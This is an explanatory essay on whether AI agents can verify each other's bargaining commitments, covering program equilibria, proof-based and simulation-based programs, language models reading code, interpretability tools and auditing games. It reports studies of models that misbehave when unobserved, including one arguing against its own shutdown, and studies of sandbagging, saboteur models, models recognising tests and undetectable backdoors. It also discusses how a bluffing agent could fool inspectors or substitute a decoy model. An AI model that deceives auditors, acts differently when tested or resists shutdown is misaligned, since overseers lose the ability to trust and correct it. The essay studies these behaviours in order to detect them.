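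B's program answers by simulating A's program, which simulates B's again, and so on. To stop this going on forever, the programs share a random number between 0 and 1 at each level of simulation. Once the number is below ε at two levels in a row, both programs disclose and cooperate there without further checks. The programs one level up then respond by cooperating too, and this continues back to the real decision. No program can detect which level it is on, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there but cheat in the real dispute.

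Suppose instead that B's program would disclose whatever A asks for but then attack the weak point. A's simulation would show the attack, so A's program would normally keep the weak point secret and punish B. There is a small chance that the random numbers lead it to disclose or cooperate anyway. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a side can gain no more by switching to another program than

M × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

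where M is the largest payoff available to either side. If M is 100 units and ε is 1 percent, the limit is about 2 units. Lowering ε to 0.1 percent reduces it to about 0.2, but the simulations get much deeper. Two low numbers in a row take about 10,000 levels on average when ε is 1 percent, and about a million when it is 0.1 percent. Since each disclosure check needs two further simulations, the programs would have to reuse earlier answers to finish in a reasonable time. They also cut some simulations short, so they occasionally punish a program that would have cooperated.

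If B runs A's program, B may be able to read A's secrets from the code. One remedy is to keep the secrets in a separate module. Another is a sealed box in which copies of the two agents inspect each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies work out what each device would do and report only the resulting actions and disclosures to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. B's copy could then see all of A's code, while the original B would learn only that it should offer 70. The original B could infer that A was strong, but not where A's weak point was.

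Both agents have to trust the box, but they don't need a mediator to make decisions for them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest the box might be built with secure multi-party computation, cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data.

### What the agents need before they can use it

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal, and wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities it requires. Each side must be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. Both need access to the same trustworthy random numbers, and the model assumes they start with the same beliefs about how common each type is. How to implement the program in machine learning was also an open question, although they expected a neural network could learn the parts that choose actions. Developers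 working separately might build devices that can't verify each other, particularly if an agent's commitments are implicit in the parameters of a neural network.

Under these assumptions, most of a committed agent's problem is already solved. If B can read A's device and see that it will fight for 60, A no longer has to prove its commitment. Conditional disclosure can then protect whatever else B might find, but it can't lower A's demand, because an A already bound to 60 will reject any deal that gives it less.

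The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but agents may not reach them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that if two fixed actions are an equilibrium in an ordinary game, programs that always take those actions are also an equilibrium, however much of each other's code they can read. In the earlier dispute, where whoever struck first had a 75 percent chance of winning, neither side gains by waiting if it knows the other will strike, because a fight is worth 30 to each side if both strike and only 5 to a side that waits. Two programs that always strike are therefore an equilibrium even when each can read the other's code.

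Agents that use conditional disclosure also have to agree on a deal. Suppose A's device accepts only a B that will offer A a share equal to A's chance of winning, and B's device accepts only an A that will settle for what a fight is worth to A. Each device rejects the other agent and punishes it, so they fight every time. Without the devices, they would have fought only when A was strong, which is a quarter of the time. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise this danger and say agents will need to agree on a division beforehand or be flexible about which of several fair divisions they accept.

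## What reading an agent's program can prove

Conditional disclosure works only if each side can tell from the other's program what it will do. This is easiest when an agent runs on ordinary source code. Suppose A in the dispute over 100 units runs this program:

```
def A(share):
    if share >= 60:
        return ACCEPT
    else:
        return FIGHT
```

B no longer has to rely on A's claims. The program takes one input, the share that B offers, and every offer below 60 leads to a fight. Nothing in it allows A to reconsider after a refusal. If this is the program that will act, B can assign probability 1 to A being committed and concede, because conceding leaves B with 40 and a fight is worth only 30.

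B has to check what the code does, not what its words suggest. A routine named FIGHT could do nothing. Around 2014, programmers held a tournament for programs that could read each other's code, and many entries only checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. In episode *49* of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld said that, as he remembers it, the winning program contained such words and still did not cooperate.

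### Why no method works on every program

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns questions about what a program does rather than how it is written. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.

To see why, suppose someone had written a procedure called Checker that could always tell whether a program fights when B refuses its demand. A programmer could then write this:

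```
def Contrary(share):
    if share >= 60:
        return ACCEPT
    if Checker(Contrary) == "fights when refused":
        return BACK_DOWN
    else:
        return FIGHT
```

If Checker answers that Contrary will fight, Contrary backs down. If Checker answers that Contrary will back down, Contrary fights. Checker is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, count this among the main practical obstacles to agents that respond to each other's code. But B has to check only one program, and A's owner decides how to write it. If offers come in whole units and the program always finishes quickly, B can run it on all 101 possible offers. B can't do this when the input is a long negotiation, which could go in more ways than anyone could test.

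B can also test for a stricter property when the one it cares about has no general test. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a program's output depends on its private random numbers, so Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, check whether the program reads those numbers at all. This test rejects some harmless programs, but programmers can rewrite them to pass. Similarly, B could concede only to programs that handle a refusal in one short, self-contained piece of code. A committed A would lose little by complying, so B could reasonably suspect an A that submitted something more tangled.

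A's owner can also supply a proof of the commitment with the code. Checking the proof is quick, even if finding it took a long time.

B should call unless it can prove that A will fight. If B instead conceded unless it could prove that A was bluffing, A could win 60 units just by being hard to read. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program with a similar weakness. The program cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will defect. Against an opponent that always defects, it finds the proof if the limit is a billion characters, but if the limit is 10 characters, the proof doesn't fit and the program cooperates.

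### Programs that read each other

A's short program ignores B's program. If each side's choice depends on the other's, it can be unclear what either will do. Suppose A fights exactly when B refuses, and B refuses exactly when A does not fight. If B refuses, A fights, but then B's policy requires it to concede. If B concedes, A does not fight, but then B's policy requires it to refuse. Bastianello and Ismail (2021) show in *Conditional strategy equilibrium* that some pairs of conditional policies are consistent with no outcome, as here, and others with several. B can avoid this circularity by responding to A's program instead of A's choice, because the program determines what A would do after a refusal even if B never refuses. But if A's program also responds to B's program, another circularity can arise.

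Researchers mostly study this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do it than if neither does. An example is the earlier dispute in which striking first gives a 75 percent chance of winning. If both sides wait, each gets 50, and if both strike, each gets 30. If only one strikes, it gets 55 and the other gets 5. Each side therefore does better by striking, whatever the other does.

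Suppose each side submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither side could gain by submitting a different program. Three kinds of program can make waiting an equilibrium.

**Matching text.** In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that waits only for an exact copy of itself:

```
def Match(other):
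    if other has the same text as Match:
        return WAIT
    else:
        return STRIKE
```

If B submits Match, A gets 50 by submitting it too. If A submits any other program, B strikes and A gets at most 30. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for programs of this kind, much like the later one for conditional disclosure. But in *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) considers the arrangement too fragile to be likely in practice. One extra space in A's code would make both sides strike.

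**Searching for a proof.** Critch and colleagues study a program that does not depend on exact wording:

```
def Prove(other):
    search every proof of up to k characters
    if one shows that other(Prove) returns WAIT:
        return WAIT
    else:
        return STRIKE
```

When this program meets its own copy, both wait if k is large enough. This result is hard to predict, because each copy seems to need a proof that the other has already found a proof. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95 percent guessed that the search would fail and the programs would strike. To see why both wait, let P be the statement that they do. If a short enough proof of P existed, each copy would find it and wait, so P would be true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also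 prove P. The proof therefore exists, and both copies find it.

The same logic can produce a fight. If a program waits unless it can prove that the other side will strike, two copies of it will strike each other, because the prediction that they will strike is also self-fulfilling. This happens even though the program seems more trusting than Prove.

**Simulation.** Oesterheld's program is the simpler one on which DiGiovanni and Clifton built theirs. It usually runs the other program and copies its choice:

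```
def Simulate(other):
    with probability ε:
        return WAIT
    otherwise:
        return other(Simulate)
```

The small chance ε of waiting without looking keeps two copies from simulating each other forever. The simulations stop after about 1/ε levels on average, or 100 if ε is 1 percent. The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld told Filan that a program like Simulate and one like Prove also cooperate with each other, so the two owners don't have to choose the same method.

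Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation works even on code too opaque to prove anything about, such as a large neural network. Simulation is harder with three or more sides, because each simulation would start at least two more and the number would grow exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solve this with shared random numbers that set in advance how deep the simulations go.

When only A reveals its code, and A's program does not depend on B's, B can run A's program and then decide, so none of the above is necessary.

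### When the other side never yields

Against a program that always strikes, Match strikes because the text differs. Prove strikes whatever the value of k, because the claim that the other side will wait is false and so can't be proved. If ε is 1 percent, Simulate strikes 99 percent of the time. In the remaining 1 percent it waits and gets 5, so its average is 29.75 instead of 30.

A player loses nothing by striking back in this game, because it is the best reply to a strike. Fighting is not the best reply to an A that is bound to demand 60. If B used any of the three programs to accept an even split from a partner that would accept one too, and to fight everyone else, it would fight this A and get 30 instead of the 40 it would get by conceding. Such a program is worth using only if A's owner learns of it in time and gives A a smaller demand.

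B can also use the same three methods to find out whether A would fight if refused, and concede only if the answer is yes. Here A never accepts less than 60, however its code is written:

| How B checks | A uses a text B already knows | A's code is clear but worded differently | A's code is tangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the text | concedes | calls, and they fight | calls, and they fight |
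| Searches for a proof | concedes | concedes | calls if the search fails, and they fight |
| Runs the program on a refusal | concedes | concedes | concedes |

Running the program seems to work best, but only if A behaves the same way in a trial as in the real dispute. A proof holds for every case included in its statement, whether or not anyone is testing A.

A commitment that ignores the other side's program is the easiest kind to prove, because nothing in it is circular. A more sophisticated A might search for a proof that B will fight back, and fight only if it finds none. B could then predict a fight only by proving that A's search will fail. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* shows that such a proof can be longer than any proof the search would consider. How much longer is an open question in logic, which leaves 9 of the paper's 78 program pairings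 undecided. An owner who wants others to believe a threat should therefore write the fight as a direct instruction, not as the result of a failed search.

### Seeing only part of a program

B may not see all of A's code. It may only be able to question A, or may know only which company built it. The same paper models this by giving each program a belief instead of its opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A program cooperates if it puts enough probability on opponents with which it would cooperate, and the probability it requires is its caution. B's rule in the dispute over 100 units has the same form, since B concedes if it thinks A is at least two thirds likely to be committed.

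The experiments used eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received information about its opponent, based either on the opponent's behavior or on how the opponent's code was written. Transparency ran from 0, where this information revealed nothing about which opponent the program faced, to 1, where it identified the opponent exactly.

At each level of caution, full cooperation was an equilibrium whenever transparency was at or above a threshold. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. At a caution of 1, the threshold for each kind was complete transparency. Cooperation became possible abruptly. At a caution of 0.8, for example, every equilibrium was mutual betrayal at a transparency of 0.47, and a fully cooperative one appeared at 0.48.

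The paper also reports simulations of populations in which the programs that earned more became more common. Every population above the threshold reached full cooperation, and none below it did. These sharp thresholds hold only under one answer to the open question about proof length. Under the other answer, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

None of these experiments involved threats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides gain when each can see that the other will cooperate, but B gives up 60 units when it sees more clearly that A is committed. The thresholds therefore do not show how much B would have to see before a threat worked.

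A more directly useful theorem in the paper assumes that each side can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. If neither side picks its program at random, the programs can then sustain only outcomes that were already equilibria without them. Black-box testing, in which B sees A's answers but not its code, easily runs into this problem. B might make 1,000 trial refusals and see A choose to fight every time. But if A can tell the trials from the real dispute, an uncommitted A can pass all of them and then back down. B would therefore learn nothing from the tests and would have to treat A's claim as it did before.

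### How well language models read code

Language models offer a way to judge programs that are too complicated for a quick proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84.2 percent, so it was not just relying on helpful names. Models did significantly worse on strategies that made random choices. Newer models are better than o4-mini and would probably score higher. The task was narrow, since the researchers could find the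 right answers by running each strategy for ten rounds.

An imperfect reader could still help B a great deal. In the version of the dispute where every A claims to be committed and 40 percent are telling the truth, B calls everyone and the average loss is 16 units. Suppose a reader correctly classifies 88 percent of committed As and 88 percent of uncommitted ones. Then 83 percent of the As it classifies as committed really are, so B concedes to everyone in that group and calls the rest. Fights occur in 4.8 percent of disputes, and the average loss falls to 1.9 units. At 84.2 percent accuracy, the average loss is 2.5 units.

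This calculation assumes that the reader's mistakes are accidental, but a bluffer can look for them. If A's owner has access to the same reader, and each rewrite of an uncommitted program has a 12 percent chance of fooling it, the owner needs about eight attempts on average. Even if every committed A passes, once more than a third of uncommitted As also pass, B should stop conceding and go back to calling everyone, so the reader no longer helps it. B therefore needs to know how well the reader does on code written to mislead it, which these accuracy figures do not measure.

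Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, and before each new round the agents could read their opponent's previous program and revise their own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. GPT-4o, another language model, classified the tactics in each program. Only the agents told to deceive made much use of feints, code designed mainly to mislead the opponent. They also tried to exploit their opponents most often, yet did not substantially outscore them.

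This is only mildly reassuring, because a false commitment has to work only once, and these opponents could see how each program had behaved and respond in the next round. The programs also came to rely less on inspecting the opponent's code after the first round. In the researchers' simulations of which kinds of agent would spread, the result depended on the game. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins on a grid, agents that maximised only their own payoff displaced both the deceptive and the cooperative ones. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of deceptive agents was stable, and so was a population of cooperative ones.

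Lin and colleagues describe language models as approximate interpreters of code, which they see as a relaxation of formal verification. This approach let their agents adapt to each other's programs in several coordination games and a foraging game. An approximate reading is often enough for partners with a common interest, but a bluffer gains from any difference between that reading and what the program actually does.

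### What a proof costs now

A bluffer can't get past a sound proof checker by rewriting its program, because no proof exists that an uncommitted program will fight. The traditional drawback is that proofs take a lot of work to write. A program such as Prove, which tries every possible text, takes exponentially longer as the proof gets longer. Critch and colleagues expected better search methods to make such programs practical, and AI systems can now write long formal proofs.

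The best evidence of how much work the proofs take comes from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, published in November 2026. Its results rest on about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of the lines prove one technical condition that Critch and colleagues had assumed in a stronger form. To know what the theorems mean, readers need to understand their statements and ten basic definitions, but they don't have to trust the AI agents or read all the code.

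The formal proofs also showed that experts had misread a program of a few lines that reasons about itself. The program strikes if it can prove "if I wait, the other side will strike", and otherwise waits. It strikes against everyone once its search limit is large enough, but Critch and colleagues had set it as an easy exercise, with the answer that it waits against an opponent that always waits. If the program strikes, it does not wait, so the statement "if I wait, the other side will strike" is true by default. A proof that it strikes would therefore make it strike, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

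These proofs concern small programs in a simple game, and most of the effort went into general theory that others can reuse. They do not show how much work it would take to prove a commitment in a working agent, whose code may call many other programs. For a commitment as simple as A's, the proof would be trivial. For a larger agent, A's owner could have an AI system write the proof, so that B would only have to check it. B would still have to make sure that the theorem covers the right thing, because a proof that the program returns FIGHT after every offer below 60 is worth little if returning FIGHT does not start a fight.

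Source code may also be only a small part of the agent. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) extends the theory to agents described by lists of numbers, such as neural networks. It assumes a known rule for turning those numbers into behaviour, but for a large network it is hard to work out what behaviour the numbers produce.

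## What reading a neural network's weights can establish

The short program in the last section has a line that makes A fight after a refusal. Most AI agents have no such line, because they run on neural networks. A network turns its input into numbers, combines them with fixed numbers called weights, and turns the result into text or actions. A large language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them all together. If such a model has a disposition never to concede, it comes from the combined effect of a great many of them, so B can't look it up.

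A's weights determine how it responds, apart from any deliberate randomness. With a copy of them, B can compute A's response to any message. But B lacks a short description that covers all the responses at once.

This is largely a result of training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a small network that plays the computer game Breakout, without training it. Only about 4 percent of its 20,486 weights were not zero. Two AI models translated the network back into Python programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Trained networks use nearly all their weights, and Astra read them less well. From the weights of networks trained on three new games, it worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a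 mole in Whac-A-Mole. B's question about A is more like a question about the rules, since it concerns what A does and when.

B can run a trained network on test cases, look inside it while it runs, or try to prove something about it.

### Running the model on test cases

B can stage the dispute as often as it likes, refusing A's demand each time and checking whether A fights. If A fights in all 1,000 independent trials, B can be 95 percent confident that A would back down in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 disputes of the same kind. Repeated testing works on models of any size, and developers rely on it to audit their largest models before release. B doesn't need the weights if A's owner lets it send A messages, but with its own copy B can keep its questions private.

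The result holds only for disputes like the ones B staged. A small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's response, so an A that held firm in every trial might still give way if a refusal came with a plea or a side payment. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes as the blind spot of any behavioural measurement.

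If B has A's weights, it can also retrain a copy of A to see what it learns easily. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five models that misbehaved only when the prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. One of them argued against its own shutdown. Ten kinds of prompting could not distinguish these models from controls without the hidden behaviour. The researchers then trained both the models and the controls on blatant examples of the behaviour, allowing only 5 percent of the trainable parameters to change. The models that already had the behaviour learned it faster in every case. In models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, the method also detected behaviours that nobody had planted.

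B could train a copy of A to back down when refused, and compare how quickly it learns with how quickly similar models known to be committed do. If the copy learned unusually quickly, that would suggest A was bluffing. But Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and B would have to find or build suitable comparison models.

### Looking inside the model

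Interpretability tools try to make sense of a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced one such tool, which uses two more copies of the model. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstructions, so the descriptions become more informative.

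These tools work on very large models. Anthropic used this one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. It detected signs that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16 percent of cases in one safety evaluation and on 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. B could use such a tool to check whether A believed a staged refusal was real.

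The descriptions are sometimes false, however, and Anthropic reads them for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions more accurate with a short period of extra training. But their changes did not make the tool better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Detecting this requires knowing what the model would have said without the hint, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about that.

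This is a serious limitation for B, who wants to know what A would do if refused. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Would this change your answer?* An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the three interpretability tools tested improved on reading the conversation alone. This held for both models studied and for all three AI models used to make the predictions. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The natural-language tool stated such a link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

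Anyone who has the model can make the edit and see what happens, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, B can stage a refusal and see what happens. Interpretability would be most valuable when B can't stage a refusal convincingly, but B would then have to rely on the kind of prediction that these tools did not improve.

Reading the weights without running the model reveals even less. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra identified the altered model in all 10 runs when the alteration was part of its training from the start, but in only 7 of 10 when it was added afterwards, which is not clearly better than guessing. Astra never found the keyword or worked out what the altered model would do. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about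 Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which an AI model could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but could once it was able to inspect their attention patterns, which show what parts of a text a model draws on.

For small networks, B may not need the weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict deaths among simulated hospital patients and planted a relationship in the data for Astra to find. When Astra could only read the weights, it became unreliable once a network had 3,457 of them. When it could run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did as well when given only the network's predictions as when given the weights. These networks had at most 20 inputs, so a few well-chosen experiments could reveal most of what they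 did. A language model can receive far more varied inputs.

### Proving something about every input

Formal proofs about some small networks now take little computing time. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied 15 networks that a language model had written from plain-language instructions, for tasks such as checking card numbers and Sudoku grids. They proved that 12 of them gave the right answer on every input in a stated range, one of them after a correction. The largest had about 195,000 weights, and each proof took about a minute or less.

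A network that only compared an offer with 60 would be easy to certify this way. But most of these proofs rely on weights that are small integers or short binary fractions, which ordinary training does not produce. They also assume a particular standard of computer arithmetic, and some of the faster, less precise settings common in AI would invalidate them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that for a rule that stands on its own, an ordinary program is simpler than a network.

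Language models are much harder to verify. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^50 possible messages of just ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier which can only run the model may, in the worst case, have to try every one. Other verifiers calculate limits on what each layer of a network can output. According to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), the errors in these limits build up so much across a language model's attention layers that the final limits are too loose to be useful. That paper therefore certifies only the last stage of a model that classifies text.

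B would also have to define what it wanted to prove, which is difficult because a refusal in conversation might be a delay, a lower counter-offer or a conditional yes. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that if people could define correct behaviour precisely, they probably would not need a neural network.

A's owner can avoid much of this difficulty by taking the decision away from the network. A language model could conduct the negotiation, and a short program could then compare the final offer with 60 and fight if it was lower. B would only have to check the program and confirm that the language model had no other way to accept an offer. A would lose flexibility only over the minimum it accepts, which it wants to be fixed anyway.

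### What auditing games have found

If the decision stays inside the network, the best evidence about what inspectors can discover comes from auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden disposition and others try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 game in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a secret objective and three of four human teams found it.

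Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent solved it 13 percent of the time, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a way to search the model's training data were key to solving it.

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its natural-language interpretability tool could help an auditor find a model's hidden motivation without access to the training data. That one motivation was behind dozens of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor succeeded less than 3 percent of the time with other interpretability tools, and 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new one. Access to the model's internals clearly helped, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

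Sheshadri and colleagues tested more models and found less benefit. They built 56 versions of a model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the guesses included the right answer 35.5 percent of the time. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent, and all three prompted the model in varied ways without using its internals. Tools that did use the internals helped with some versions, but on those with the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse on average than conversation alone.

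One reason is that the auditor often misused the tools or followed false leads from them. The auditor was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might do better. But these results give B little reason to think that having A's weights is enough to learn A's disposition.

### Finding a commitment and ruling out a bluff

The models in these games concealed their aims, whereas a committed A wants B to find its commitment. A can tell B exactly what to look for, which removes much of the difficulty. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. In one case, a tool pointed to features of programming tests that were directly related to the hidden behaviour, and the auditor still failed to guess the behaviour.

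The closest experiment to a committed A used models that had something to hide but did not try to hide it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to avoid detection, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated one classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these got lost among thousands of transcripts.

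If A is bluffing, it wants B to find a commitment that isn't there. B can expose the bluff by finding a situation in which A would back down, but failing to find one may only mean that B hasn't looked in the right place. Ruling out a bluff is therefore harder than finding a genuine commitment, because B must be satisfied that A would fight in every relevant situation. A's owner can also prepare for the tests it expects. In theory, a disposition can remain hidden even from an inspector with full access to the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain kinds of model under standard cryptographic assumptions.

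In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models to fool a team of inspectors. Two of the models performed below their real ability on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting quirks. When the inspectors could prompt the models and examine their internals, they classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and accusing all three harmless models. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly. An inspector of commitments could likewise pass a bluffer or fail a committed agent.

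Bluffing is not easy either, because the model has to hold firm during the inspection and give way in the real dispute. It must therefore be able to tell the two apart, unless its owner can replace or override it after the inspection. If A is committed, it can also make itself easier to inspect, for example by disclosing its training data.

### How accurate an inspection has to be

An inspection that makes mistakes can still help B, as a fallible reader of code can. In the earlier dispute, 40 percent of As are committed, and an uncommitted A can either bluff or admit that it is free and take an even split. Without inspection, fights occur in 20 percent of disputes and destroy 8 units on average. Suppose B inspects every A that claims to be committed, and both sides know how often the inspection is wrong. Let f be the share of committed As that fail the inspection, and g the share of uncommitted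 As that pass.

If both are 10 percent, more than 99 percent of the As that pass are committed, and B concedes to them. Failed claims are less clear. If B conceded to all of them, every uncommitted A would bluff. If B called them all, no uncommitted A would bluff, so the only As to fail would be committed ones, and B would do better to concede. In equilibrium, B is therefore indifferent, which requires two thirds of failed claims to be genuine. If b is the share of uncommitted As that bluff, then

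0.4f / (0.4f + 0.6b(1 − g)) = 2/3, so b = f / (3(1 − g)).

This gives about 4 percent. Let q be the share of failed claims that B calls. A bluff has to be worth the same 50 units as an admission:

60 − 20q(1 − g) = 50, so q = 1 / (2(1 − g)).

B therefore calls about 56 percent of failed claims. A fight happens only when a committed A fails the inspection and B calls its claim, which occurs in about 2 percent of disputes (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.56). The average loss falls from 8 units to about 0.9. A committed A now averages 58.3 units instead of 45, and B averages 45.8 instead of 44.

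Other error rates give the following results:

| Committed As that fail | Uncommitted As that pass | Uncommitted As that bluff | Chance of a fight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 2.2% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 50% | 7% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 10% | 19% | 11% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 33% | 20% | 8 |

As long as no more than half of uncommitted As would pass, the average loss is 8f/(1 − g). Failing committed As therefore adds more to the loss than passing uncommitted ones, because committed As fight. If more than half would pass, bluffing would be worthwhile even if B called every failed claim, so B must also call some of the As that pass, and the loss rises quickly. In the last row, both kinds of A pass equally often, so the inspection gives B no information.

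B could do better still by using a different method to reinspect any A that fails the first inspection. If the second inspection also has 10 percent error rates, its errors are independent of the first's, and B concedes to any A that passes either one, only 1 percent of committed As fail both and the average loss falls to about 0.1. But a bluffer that had learned to fool one prompting test would probably fool another, so B should combine methods that work differently, such as prompting and retraining.

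These gains depend on both sides knowing the error rates. Suppose B thinks that 10 percent of uncommitted As would pass, when the real figure is 90 percent and the As know it. Every uncommitted A then bluffs, and B averages 40.4 units, less than the 44 it would get without inspecting. If B makes the opposite mistake and ignores an accurate inspection, it goes back to calling half of all claims, and fights return to 20 percent. If uncommitted As overestimate their chances of passing and all bluff, B's best response is to call every failed claim, and fights rise from about 2 to 4 percent.

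Nobody yet knows these rates for commitments in language models. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of inspectors were too few to estimate detection rates even for the behaviour they studied. Researchers could measure how often committed agents fail inspection by building many of them and having others inspect them blind. Measuring how often bluffers pass is harder, because a determined owner may build bluffers that pass more often than the researchers' do. B can tolerate a fairly high pass rate among bluffers, but only if it knows that fewer than half of real bluffers would pass.

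## Whether the inspected agent is the one that will act

B learns only about the model it inspects, even if the inspection is perfect. An uncommitted A can give B a committed model to inspect and then use a different one in the dispute.

B can tolerate a few such decoys, just as it can tolerate an inspection that mistakenly passes a few bluffers. But if more than a third of uncommitted As have a decoy, it is no longer worthwhile for B to concede to every A that passes, and the inspection stops preventing fights.

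B also needs to know whether anyone can change or stop the inspected model before it acts.

### Telling a true copy from a fake

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a post by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, raises the possibility that advanced AI systems could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies. A reader asked how anyone would verify that they had a true copy.

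One of the authors replied that this was an important question and that the case for optimism can be overstated. Researchers had written plenty about programs that read each other's code, but the author knew of no paper that really discussed how an agent could be sure it had the other's actual code. The post assumed that very capable systems might solve such problems in ways people can't foresee. The author found this plausible but thought such systems might equally find unforeseen ways to deceive each other.

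Others in the discussion suggested giving B access to the devices A communicates from. But what runs there could still be a modified copy of a more powerful system elsewhere, so B might have to keep track of every copy, including any that are offline. A digital signature doesn't solve the problem either, because it shows only that the signer holds a certain key, and if A holds its own key, it can sign for any model. One commenter concluded that a trusted third party would probably have to vouch for the model or run the server. DiGiovanni and Clifton's sealed box, in which copies inspect each other, also works only if the right copies go into it.

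### Fingerprints and attestation

A's owner can start by publishing a hash, a short string computed from the file that contains A's weights. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. B computes the hash of its own copy, and if the two hashes match, B has the file that the owner hashed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a more elaborate fingerprint that also lets the owner prove facts about the file later without revealing all of it.

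Neither kind shows what is running. Customers who pay for access to a model have the same problem on a smaller scale, and researchers developed most of the available remedies for them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists things a provider could secretly run instead, including a smaller model, a less precise version of the same weights and a different hidden prompt. A signed receipt wouldn't help, because it comes from the party the customer suspects.

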